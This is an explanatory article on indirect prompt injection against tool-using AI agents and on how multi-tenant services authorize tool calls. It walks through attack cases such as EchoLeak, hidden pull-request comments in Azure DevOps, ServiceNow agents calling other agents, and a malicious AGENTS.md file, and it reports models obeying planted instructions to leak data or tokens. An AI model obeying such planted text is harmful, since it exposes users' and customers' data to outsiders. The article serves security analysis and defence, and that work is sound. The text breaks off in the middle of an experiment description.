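# Prompt injection and cross-tenant tool calls: how compromised inputs reach AI agents and how they are detected

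## Agents, tool calls and tenants

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which an attacker's text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In a program that only produces text, the harm is mostly bad text, but an AI agent can do more damage because it takes actions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until a task is done. A tool call is a structured request in which the model gives a tool's name and arguments for software to execute. Many of the systems behind those tools, such as booking platforms, help desks and accounting services, store many customers' records together. An agent under an attacker's influence may therefore read or change the records of a customer who has nothing to do with the task.

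On a booking platform shared by many hotels, a manager might have access to hotels A, B and C but not to hotel D. While working in A, she asks her agent to list tomorrow's arrivals with any special requests. Guests enter these requests in a note field when they book, so anyone able to make a booking can put text where the agent will read it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly this set-up, in which agents did hotel tasks for an account with access to three hotels, and in some trials a guest note contained planted instructions.

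### One turn of the loop

A model works from its context window, which is all the text it receives before producing its next output. For the manager's agent, this text includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the manager's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier tool calls.

The tools themselves usually run elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which a server advertises tools to an agent and executes the calls. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it has become the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. Between the model and the server stands a client, the application that runs the model. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls,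 one turn goes like this:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The booking server might offer `get_reservations`, with arguments for the hotel, the date and the number of rows. The client puts these descriptions into the context window.
2. The model writes a proposed call, here `get_reservations` with hotel A and tomorrow's date.
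3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs it, in this case as a database query, and returns the reservations, guest notes included.
5. The client adds the result to the context window, and the model either writes another call or answers the manager.

The tool-call boundary consists of two points, one between the model's proposed call and its execution, and one between the tool's result and the model's next step. Ordinary software runs at both, so a developer can add checks there.

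The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can choose and invoke them without the user naming them. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call and that the client show the user the arguments first. It requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls.

A schema can require the hotel argument to be a string or come from a fixed list, but it can't ensure that the argument is the hotel the manager meant. Baig and colleagues point out that the model samples argument values from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the context window, including whatever the agent has just retrieved.

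More identifiers now pass through the model than before. The protocol revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished booking, now returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model copies into the arguments of its next call. In their release post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) argue that this works better than session state hidden in the transport, because the model can see the handle and pass it from tool to tool. The security drawback is that the handle becomes one more piece of model output. According to the specification, "a handle is a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it.

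### Instructions and data in one stream

The term "prompt injection" comes from *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3 abandon the translation and print something else. Developers at the time built such services by joining their own instruction and the user's text into a single string. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on programs that paste a user's text into a database query, where part of the text then runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of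 the time.

A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which parts came from the system prompt, the user and tools, and they train models to discount instructions in tool results. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and training only changes how likely the model is to respect them. Nothing in the model keeps instructions separate from data the way a database driver does with parameterized queries. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces prompt injection to this architecture, in which instructions and untrusted data share a context.

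Baig and colleagues overstate the problem for recent models when they describe a defensive instruction in the prompt as competing with the attacker's text "on equal footing". In their own trials, where the tool accepted a hotel argument, a planted guest note led a Gemini 3.1 Pro configuration to read another hotel's reservations in 9 of 18 trials, while Claude Opus 5 did so in none of 13. Training can evidently get a model to separate instructions from planted text fairly well. This is still only a tendency and has to be measured, and no failures in 13 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five.

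Injection is direct when the user types the malicious text and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads. Early work focused on direct injection. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that Perez and Ribeiro (2022) sorted attackers' aims into goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task with another, and prompt leaking, which gets the model to reveal its system prompt. In both cases the attacker is the user and is after the model's text output.

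Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, people had assumed that the person prompting a model was its user. But applications had begun to retrieve outside content and call other services, so an attacker with no access to an application could plant text in data it was likely to retrieve. The researchers demonstrated this on applications they had built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The injected instructions can reach an agent that has more authority than the attacker. For example, a hotel guest with no account for the staff tools could hide instructions in a booking note, which an agent then reads while working with the manager's account.

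Direct injection is still a risk on a shared service because the manager, or someone using her computer, may try to persuade the agent to access hotel D.

### Principals, entitlements and scope

A multi-tenant service runs one system for many customers, called tenants, and must keep each tenant's data separate. Baig and colleagues studied a hotel-management system in commercial use whose tenants share the same database tables. Most tables have a column that records which hotel each row belongs to, and the software adds a filter on that column to its queries. A query without the filter returns every hotel's rows, with no error message.

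To choose the filter, the server must identify the principal, which is the authenticated user or account on whose behalf the agent acts. In the example, the principal is the manager. Her credential is typically a signed token that a separate identity service issues after she logs in. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require a server to check that a token was issued for its own use, so that a token meant for one service cannot be used to access another. A token shows which account a request belongs to but not who currently holds the token, so a stolen token works as well as it did before the theft.

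The entitlement is the set of tenants the principal may reach. Baig and colleagues write it as E(p), so for the manager E(p) = {A, B, C}. The working tenant is the one the current task concerns, here A. The scope is the set of tenants the server actually applies to a call, which should be {A} for the list of tomorrow's arrivals.

The call can go wrong in two ways. If its scope includes D, it exceeds the manager's entitlement, and the server can detect this from the credential alone by testing whether the scope is a subset of E(p). If the scope includes B, the call passes that test because the manager is allowed to see hotel B, and on another day she might well ask for a comparison of A and B. The call is wrong only because today's task concerns A, and the server often has no reliable record of the task. Validating the hotel argument against the entitlement therefore blocks access to D but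 not to B.

The harm from a stray read of B depends on who owns the hotels. If one company owns all three, the manager's employer has perhaps lost nothing. If she works for a firm that manages them for three different owners, data may pass between customers who have good reason to keep it separate, for instance when the agent writes B's figures into a report for A's owner. The formal goal in *The Stochastic Deputy*, scope confinement, requires only that every row a session returns belong to some tenant in E(p). Baig and colleagues acknowledge that this does not restrict a session to the one tenant the user intended.

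### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One day a user gave BILL as the name of the file for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

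The compiler is the confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its requester and is led to use that authority for the requester. Hardy explains that the compiler's authority came from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission on its own directory, and that it could not indicate which of the two it was using for a given file. The compiler could not solve this by refusing names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. A list of forbidden files was also impractical, because it would have needed an update with every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but then found applications that needed more than two.

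Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorize its use. The user would have passed the compiler a capability for his output file, but he could not have passed one for BILL because he had none.

In the hotel example, the agent is a deputy with the manager's authority over three hotels, and the requester is a guest with authority over none. The hotel argument works like the file name at Tymshare. It selects which records to fetch, and the credential provides the permission to fetch them. The agent is a harder case than Hardy's compiler, an ordinary program that programmers could at least try to rewrite to keep its two authorities separate. An agent's choice of argument can vary between identical runs, and the text that influences that choice comes through the same channel as the manager's request.

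The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack in which a malicious client exploits a proxy server to obtain authorization codes without the user's consent. Hardy's broader sense is the one that fits the hotel case.

### Three boundaries that reports often blur

"The agent leaked someone else's data" can describe a breach of at least three different boundaries.

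A tool call can expose one user's data to another user of the same application. The security firm Quarkslab demonstrated this with a medical assistant that had a tool for retrieving a patient's history by patient number. Logged in as one patient, the testers asked for another's record and got it. A line in the system prompt restricting the assistant to the current patient stopped the plain request, but hidden instructions in a web page got past it. The attack failed once the testers changed the tool to compare the patient number with the login session. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. A newer model might well have resisted the web page, but the original tool would still have lacked that check. Because all the patients belonged to one application, the demonstration provides little evidence about how a service keeps its customers' data separate.

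Another boundary separates projects within one organisation, such as a software company's public and private code repositories, or hotel A's payroll and its housekeeping schedule. A breach of this boundary can be damaging, particularly if private material becomes public, but it involves only one customer's data.

The tenant boundary separates one customer from another, such as hotel A from hotel D. The service's operator has promised each customer that it will maintain this boundary, and neither hotel can repair it alone.

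A single request can involve two deputies, the agent and the server behind it. The agent holds the manager's authority over hotels A, B and C, while the server commonly holds a database account that can read every hotel's rows, including D's. An injected agent can reach B by misusing the manager's authority, even when the server works as designed. To reach D with the manager's credential, it also needs a fault in the server, such as a missing filter.

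### Rates of detection and of attack

Studies of defences often report a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, and an attack success rate, which is the share of attack trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share it misses. A missed attack can still fail, because the model may ignore the planted text or the server may refuse the call. Baig and colleagues therefore recorded attempts and disclosures separately.

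A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how common attacks are. Suppose the platform receives 100,000 guest notes a day and ten contain an injection. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless notes will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which nine or ten are real.

Attack success rates have a different weakness, which is that they don't account for repeated attempts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* proposes reporting the probability p that a given attack succeeds, and says near-certain success takes roughly 1/p attempts. But if the attempts are independent, 1/p is only the average number needed for a first success. With p at 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. On a platform with free cancellation, an attacker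 may be able to make 300 bookings without spending any money.

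## How an outsider's text reaches an agent

The guest's note reached the manager's agent because the agent fetched it while doing its work. Outsiders' text can also enter the context window by other routes, which differ in who can write to them, when the agent reads the text, and how much of it a person would see.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the agent reads it | What a person sees |
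|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, documents and web pages | Anyone with the address; anyone who runs, comments on or advertises on a site | When it searches, summarises or browses | Often only the visible part |
| Support tickets and database rows | Any customer or guest who can fill in a form | During triage, or whenever a query returns the row | The ticket, though perhaps only after the agent has acted on it |
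| Tool results | Anyone who can write to the system behind the tool | Straight after the call | Usually the agent's answer and not the raw result |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | Before the first call, when the client loads the list of tools | Seldom more than a name and a short summary |
| Messages from other agents | Another agent and, through it, whoever wrote the text that agent read | When one agent passes on work | Nothing, unless someone opens the logs |
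| Stored memory | The user, the agent, and sometimes the author of a link the user clicks | In later sessions | The entry, if the user thinks to look for it |

These categories overlap, since an agent usually fetches an email or a ticket through a tool.

### Emails, documents and web pages

Anyone who knows an address can send an email, and an agent may read it before the recipient does. The best-known case is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using the company's mail and files. In the demonstration, an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions, and the employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search put the email into the context window along with internal documents. The instructions led Copilot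 to write private information into the web address of an image. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

Copilot used the employee's authority and read only what the employee could have opened, so checking each read against the employee's permissions would have found nothing wrong. The breach came afterwards, when the company's data went to an outsider with no account on the system. Data can therefore leave a tenant without any tool call that names a second tenant.

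Calendar invitations are a variant of the same route. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a study of what criminals sell on closed forums, describes a tool that plants instructions in a meeting's agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, so an agent that summarised the day's meetings would have read it. The sellers also offer PDF files. A sample non-disclosure agreement looked normal when opened and raised no alarm on VirusTotal, which runs files through many malware scanners. Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would act on the planted text, because of where the seller had put it in the file.

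A link can also carry an outsider's instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* (2026) relays a scenario from Microsoft in which a finance analyst receives a link to what looks like a trusted news site and asks an assistant for a summary. The end of the link, called the fragment, contains instructions, and the assistant includes the whole link in its prompt. Browsers don't send the fragment to the website, so the site's owner would not see the instructions. The damage in this scenario is a misleading summary, but it would be worse if the assistant also had tools.

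A web page often contains text its owner did not write, such as readers' comments and advertisements that load from elsewhere each time someone opens the page. Proofpoint found criminals planning to put instructions in advertisements, for instance in an image's description, which most visitors never see.

### Support tickets and database rows

A company with a help desk invites strangers to write to it, and an agent that sorts the tickets has to read every one. Each saved ticket is a row in a database, like the guest's note on the booking platform.

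Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes attacks by researchers at the security firm Trend Micro on agents with database access. In one, a ticket contains planted instructions. The agent reads the ticket during routine triage, queries the database for authentication tokens and posts them in a comment thread that customers can read. In another, the agent overwrites every customer's email address with an encrypted version that only the attacker can decrypt. It uses the database's own encryption functions, so the attacker needs no malware.

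The third attack hides text in a passport image. Banks and other firms must check their customers' identities, and some use agents to extract the details from photographed documents. The hidden text led one such agent to disclose other customers' records. In a test of 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, Park reports full or partial success against models from nearly every vendor.

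In these cases, the agent used the permissions of its service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. This is riskier than using the manager's credential, which covered only three hotels, because a service account that handles everyone's tickets generally needs access to everyone's rows. Park points out that the usual database permissions control which tables an account can use, not which rows. PostgreSQL, the database in the ticket attacks, can also restrict rows, but to do so by customer it needs a way to identify the customer for the current job, and an account shared by all jobs doesn't provide that.

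The passport attack leaked the records of a single firm's customers, who were much like the patients in Quarkslab's medical assistant, so it crossed the boundary between users of one application rather than between tenants. But it would work in much the same way if the rows belonged to separate hotels and the agent's account could read them all, which makes it a useful model for a breach between tenants.

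One of the attacks also relied on an old bug. A packaged MCP server for PostgreSQL was supposed to allow only read access, but it kept shipping with a flaw that let users bypass the restriction, which someone had publicly disclosed more than a year earlier. Connecting an agent to the server let an attacker describe the right database commands in a ticket instead of finding a way to send them. Trend Micro reported the problem to Docker, which hosted the package, in January 2026, and the package disappeared from Docker's library shortly afterwards. Park notes that users had downloaded it more than 100,000 times and infers "countless production deployments". That inference is weak, because automated systems and people trying out software account for many such downloads.

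### Tool results

In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security published an attack on Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service in which companies keep code, run builds and track work. The details come from The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026). Programmers on this service submit a change as a pull request, with a description for the colleague who will review it. The description can include comments that the web page doesn't display. When a program asks for the same description, the service returns the comments in full. The attack went as follows:

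1. A contributor to one project opened an ordinary-looking pull request whose description had instructions in a hidden comment.
2. A reviewer asked an agent to review it. The agent fetched the description with a tool called `repo_get_pull_request_by_id`.
3. The agent then started an automated build in a different project and read a confidential wiki page that the contributor had no right to open.
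4. It posted the page's contents as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor could read them.

The agent used the reviewer's credentials throughout and had permission to make all of these calls, but it crossed the boundary between projects within an organisation. Manifold got the same result with two different agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code, so the fault was not specific to either one. Manifold considers it normal for the attacker to gain access this way, because reviewers tend to be more senior than the people whose work they review.

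For the attack to work, the attacker needed the right to submit a change, the reviewer needed more access than the attacker, and the agent had to run tools without asking for approval. The last condition probably mattered most, since a reviewer might well have refused a build in an unrelated project if the agent had asked. But Manifold expects teams to start reviews automatically, and then no one will be there to approve or refuse the agent's tool calls.

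Microsoft had already partly defended this server with spotlighting, a technique that wraps untrusted text in markers so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The tools that return wiki pages and build logs used it, but the tool that returns pull requests didn't. So the server marked the confidential page that the attacker wanted to read, but not the attacker's own text. A defence that developers have to add to each tool separately is easy to leave out, though spotlighting might not have stopped this attack anyway, because models sometimes follow instructions in marked text.

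Microsoft thanked Manifold and called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk", but did not say whether it would change the code. It noted that an attacker must already have write access to a project, and advised customers to restrict access and to review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool. Such a review doesn't help much against text that the review page hides. As of 21 July 2026, The Hacker News had found no fixed release and no entry for the flaw in public vulnerability databases.

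Microsoft did patch a similar flaw at GitHub, which it owns. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes how Orca Security hid instructions in a GitHub issue (a bug report or request attached to a code project). When a developer opened a coding workspace from the issue, GitHub Copilot automatically received the issue's text as a prompt. The hidden instructions led Copilot to send a privileged access token to an outside server.

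Willison, who named prompt injection, calls the combination behind many of these cases the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. The Azure DevOps agent had all three. It could send data out by posting a comment, a permission that hardly looks dangerous to someone deciding which tools to allow.

### Tool descriptions from third parties

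Because the client loads every tool's description at the start, a malicious description can influence a task that never uses its tool. For example, if the hotel manager adds a restaurant-booking tool from another company, that tool's description sits in the same context window as the description of `get_reservations`. Text planted in the new description can then affect how the agent uses `get_reservations`. The outside company can also change the description after the manager has approved the tool.

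Agents also load third-party text through "skills", packages that add a capability to an agent and whose instructions go into its context window. On 1 February 2026, Levi, who writes a personal blog, found nine malicious skills from a single publisher on ClawdHub, a skill marketplace. The skills had about 6,880 downloads in total. This is one person's account of a live campaign, and the download count doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions.

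### Messages from other agents

Some platforms divide work among several agents, each with its own tools, and let them call on one another. One is ServiceNow, which companies use for support tickets and internal requests. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni tested this arrangement in late 2025, and AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports the result from an interview with him.

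Costello added an instruction to a ticket, telling any AI agent that read it to get sensitive data from another user's ticket in the same application. The agent that read it had a simple job, such as sorting tickets into categories, but it carried out the instruction by calling on other agents, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email. All the agents ran with the authority of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator. AdExchanger does not report that any agent accessed another ServiceNow customer's data.

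Costello says ServiceNow answered that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, crediting AppOmni. The feature was still on by default in early 2026.

ServiceNow is right that customers want specialised agents to pass work to each other and that no agent in the test exceeded its permissions. But an administrator granted those permissions, while the request came from whoever wrote the ticket, so this is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Costello would like the feature to be off by default, which seems reasonable. He also thinks the only real fix is to have a person approve the agents' actions, which probably goes too far. If the agents had run with the authority of the person who submitted the ticket, they could not have read anyone else's records. Some legitimate jobs would then stop working, such as finding similar tickets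 from other people, but many would still work.

Planted text also gains trust as it moves between agents. The first agent found the attacker's instruction in a ticket, and developers train models to be wary of instructions there. The second agent received an ordinary request from another agent on the same platform, which may not have repeated any of the attacker's wording. Checking the sender's identity would not have helped, because the first agent really did send the request. The message carried no record that an outsider's text had prompted it.

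The same thing could happen on the booking platform. Suppose one agent summarises the guests' requests each morning and another uses the summary to assign rooms. If a planted note leads the first agent to write that the manager wants a certain change, the second agent can't distinguish this from a real instruction unless ordinary software tracks where each part of the summary came from. The first agent can therefore cause harm once another agent acts on what it writes, though a security reviewer might have judged it harmless because it can only read notes and write a summary.

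### Text that acts later

In most of these cases, one account writes the text and another account's agent reads it, perhaps weeks later. The service checks that the guest may leave a note, and later that the manager may read notes. Both checks correctly pass, but neither covers what the manager's agent does after reading the note.

The effect of a note therefore depends on whose agent reads it. The same note may do nothing when a receptionist's agent reads it, because that agent can only look up room numbers, but do a lot when the manager's agent reads it later. So testing an agent under an ordinary user's account can give a false sense of safety.

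SQL injection let plain data drive execution long before the AI era, though Park presents this as new. A closer precedent for text that takes effect later is stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script in a comment and it runs in the browser of the next person who opens the page.

Many assistants store facts about a user in memory and add them to the context window of later conversations, so an instruction saved once can keep working after the page or email it came from is gone. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that companies were already using this for marketing by putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies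 in 14 industries. It has added defences to Copilot, and said the technique also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and others.

This doesn't fit neatly into direct or indirect injection, because the user submits the prompt but somebody else wrote it. It stays within one account, but an agent on a shared service may keep a common memory for a whole team, and a badly built agent might keep one for all tenants. Text an agent saved while working for hotel D could then influence a later task for hotel A.

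### Attacks in use

EchoLeak, the ServiceNow test and the Trend Micro and Azure DevOps attacks were all demonstrations by researchers. The Hacker News knew of no use of the Azure DevOps technique outside Manifold's testing. Criminals are trying prompt injection, but there is much less evidence that it works for them.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, catalogues injections on live web pages. The group counted 22 techniques for writing and placing the injected text. The apparent aims included unauthorized payments, leaks of sensitive information, destruction of data and better search rankings for a phishing site. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad.

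Unit 42 concludes that criminals are actively using the technique as a weapon. That is a fair description of the attempts, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an ad reviewer in real use. It rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because it could see little of what succeeded. "Data destruction" on its list therefore means that somebody wrote a page with instructions for an agent to destroy data, whether or not any agent did so.

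Other findings from the web have the same limitation. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live campaigns, a payment scam and an imitation of a cryptocurrency platform. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and Forcepoint also found planted instructions on public pages. A scam page costs almost nothing to put up, so its existence is weak evidence that agents fall for it. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Proofpoint sell protection against these attacks, so they have some reason to emphasise the danger.

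A case from a real customer's computer is more worrying than the web pages alone, because working instructions had reached a victim's machine. Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers leave instructions for them. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm Forever Security found a malicious one, disguised as engineering notes, in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which would have let the attacker make requests as the customer. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did any real damage. It could not establish how the file had arrived and assumes that a compromised website placed it there through the browser. When the firm tried the attack itself, both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code followed the instructions. All of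 this evidence comes from a single firm.

None of these reports describes a criminal using planted text to reach another tenant's records. The attackers wanted money, credentials or a favourable decision from an automated system, and an agent with one person's access is enough for most of those aims.

Proofpoint found criminal-forum advertisements for tools that generate malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, and Proofpoint had not seen these techniques in regular or large-scale use. It guesses that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well, but it expects more of them to try these techniques as companies deploy more agents.

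## How a valid tool call comes to name another tenant

In many shared services, the caller puts a customer's identifier in the request, and the server checks that the account may see that customer's records before running the query. Baig and colleagues call this pattern parameter-mediated authorization. When principal p sends a call that names tenant t, the server returns Rows(t), the rows that belong to t, if t is in the entitlement E(p), and refuses otherwise. On the booking platform, the manager's agent can get hotel B's reservations by passing B as the hotel argument, but the server refuses a call that names D.

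Commercial products already require arguments of this kind. According to Atlassian's *Supported tools*, every tool call to the company's MCP server needs a `cloudId`, which identifies one customer site. The agent must first call a tool that lists every site the user can access, along with the identifiers. A consultant who works for several clients may have several sites on that list. Since the list puts all their identifiers into the context window, planted text would not need to contain another site's identifier.

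Developers use Microsoft's Azure MCP Server to manage cloud resources. Its documentation lists an optional tenant ID among the parameters that all the tools share. A tenant here is an organisation's directory of users. According to the documentation, parameter values can come from earlier conversation, so the developer doesn't have to repeat them. Neither company's page describes a flaw, and Microsoft restricts the local version of its server to developers inside an organisation. For a user with only one site or one directory, the argument can't select anybody else's data.

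### A missing check and a check that passes

A well-known flaw in web software resembles the hotel B case but has a different cause. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), which classifies more than 100 flaws from companies' bug-bounty programmes, illustrates it with an invoicing application. A user opens invoice 1041, changes the number in the address to 1042 and gets a colleague's invoice. The server confirms that the user is logged in but does not check who owns invoice 1042.

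The software behind a model can have the same flaw, as it did in Quarkslab's medical assistant. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a public chatbot that gives an outsider someone else's order because no software behind it checks who owns the order.

Developers who build agents with standard frameworks can easily leave this check out. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. All three let a developer control which tools an agent has, but by default none refuses a call based on the account or amount the model has written. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. Developers can add the missing check, and the service behind a tool may have its own,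 so the audit shows a gap in the defaults but doesn't show that deployed agents lack protection.

Testing t against E(p) fixes the invoice flaw. In the hotel B case, that test already runs and works correctly.

### The premise about the caller

Validating the tenant argument t was good enough for ordinary software because of an assumption that developers rarely wrote down, which Baig and colleagues call premise (P). Under this premise, the caller's program text determines t for a given principal, and an adversary who controls neither that text nor the principal's credential cannot influence t.

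On the platform's ordinary web page, the manager picks hotel A from a menu, and the page's code copies A into the request. The same page may display a guest's note, but the code only displays it, so the note can't change which hotel the request names. (Strictly, the manager's choice determines t along with the code, and she may pick the wrong hotel.)

Cross-site request forgery is an earlier case in which a request carries a valid credential but the user did not intend it. A malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request, with values the attacker chose, to a service where the visitor is logged in. A common defence is for the service to require a secret value that only its own pages contain, which works because the forged request starts on someone else's page. A similar check on an agent's call would not detect that injected text had influenced the arguments, because the call still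 starts in the right program and carries the right credential.

When a model writes the call, it samples t from a distribution π that depends on the context window c:

t ~ π(· | c)

Because the guest's note is part of c, a guest can change how likely the agent is to write B without controlling the program or the manager's credential. Premise (P) is therefore false. The server's check returns the same result whether the request for hotel B came from the manager or from the note.

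Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, measured how often planted text can change an argument while the agent still performs the user's task. They built 144 pairs of test cases in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. Both cases in a pair had the same user request, but one also had content the attacker controlled, such as an email, a review or a note on a bank transaction. The attacker aimed only to change a value in the requested task, such as the recipient of a payment. With no defence, the attacker's value reached an executed call in 134 of the 144 cases with Qwen3.6-27B and in 83 with GPT-4o.

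Those rates probably don't carry over to a current agent on a booking platform. GPT-4o dates from 2024, Qwen3.6-27B is a mid-sized model, and the examples involve recipients, amounts and locations, not tenants. But the results still refute premise (P), that an outsider has no influence at all.

Forbidding the model to take argument values from retrieved text would be impractical, because many tasks require it to do so. If a guest's note asks for a ground-floor room, the note should affect which room the agent assigns, but not which hotel it looks up. Wang and colleagues write that a source can have the authority to determine one argument but not another, depending on what the user asked for. The server receives only the finished call, with no indication of which text led to which value.

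### How far one injection reaches

Baig and colleagues assume the worst about the agent, namely that the attacker fully controls which tools it calls and with what arguments. The attacker can then try every value of t. For each tenant in E(p) the server returns that tenant's rows, and for any other tenant it returns nothing. Because the agent works in a loop, one injection can produce many calls, and what the agent can read in total is the union of the results:

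Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over all t in E(p)

If the premise held, the manager's request for hotel A's arrivals could return rows only from Rows(A). When the attacker chooses t, the agent can reach Rows(A) ∪ Rows(B) ∪ Rows(C). Suppose each hotel has 5,000 reservations and 40 guests arrive at hotel A tomorrow. The task requires 40 rows, but the agent can reach 15,000, including 10,000 from hotels B and C, which are unrelated to the task.

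An operator might run 200 properties from one account. Its agent, asked for the same list of 40 arrivals, can reach a million rows, 995,000 of which belong to other hotels. An attacker also has more places to plant text, since the agent may read guest notes from any of the properties. If we count each combination of a hotel where someone plants a note and a different hotel whose data the agent then reads, the manager's account has 3 × 2 = 6 combinations and the operator's has 200 × 199 = 39,800. Baig and colleagues report that most accounts on the system they studied have small entitlements, while portfolio operators have much larger ones. An average over all accounts would hide the few where an injection could do the most damage.

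The formula gives an upper limit. An attack may reach less because a tool returns only some columns or a limited number of rows per call, or because the client stops the agent after a certain number of steps. The attacker also needs a way to get the data out. If the tools can change records as well as read them, the same union describes which hotels' records the attacker can alter, and the attacker may not need to get any data out.

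The formula does not include the model's resistance to injection. A model that resists 99 attempts in 100 makes successful attacks rarer, but an attack that succeeds can reach as much as it could with a weaker model. The size of the union depends on E(p), which an administrator sets, usually to fit the person's job rather than a single task.

### The stochastic deputy

Hardy's compiler at Tymshare also had more authority than its task needed, but an agent differs from it in ways that affect the remedy. Baig and colleagues call an agent of this kind a stochastic deputy and define it by three conditions:

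1. Delegated authority: the deputy holds authority over more resources than the request requires, and it selects which of them to use.
2. Non-deterministic selection: the selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input may lead to different choices.
3. Channel confusion: instructions and data arrive through a single channel, so anyone who can place text where the deputy reads can compete with the principal's instructions.

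The compiler met only the condition about delegated authority. A programmer could work out in advance what the compiler would do with any file name, whereas passing n tests only puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate.

The attack works because the guest note and the manager's request reach the model through the same channel. Randomness in the model's output makes failures harder to reproduce, but the attack doesn't depend on it. A developer could configure the model to give the same output every time for the same context, but a new guest note would still change the context, so even a perfectly repeatable agent would need protection.

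Baig and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that channel confusion defeats the classical remedies, including Hardy's own. If the manager's software gave the agent a capability, in Hardy's sense, for hotel A only, the agent would have no authority over hotel B to misuse, however badly it confused instructions with data. Channel confusion does defeat the remedy of teaching the agent to check whose instruction it is following. Baig and colleagues later describe their own design, which removes the tenant argument from the tool, as a form of Hardy's remedy, and that seems right.

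### An experiment with three versions of a tool

To find out how much the tenant argument matters in practice, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials in which agents did hotel tasks for an account with access to three hotels while working in one. The agents had no database credentials of their own. They used a tool server, and the researchers varied its tool:

- With a hotel argument, the agent called `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`, and the server served any hotel in the account's entitlement.
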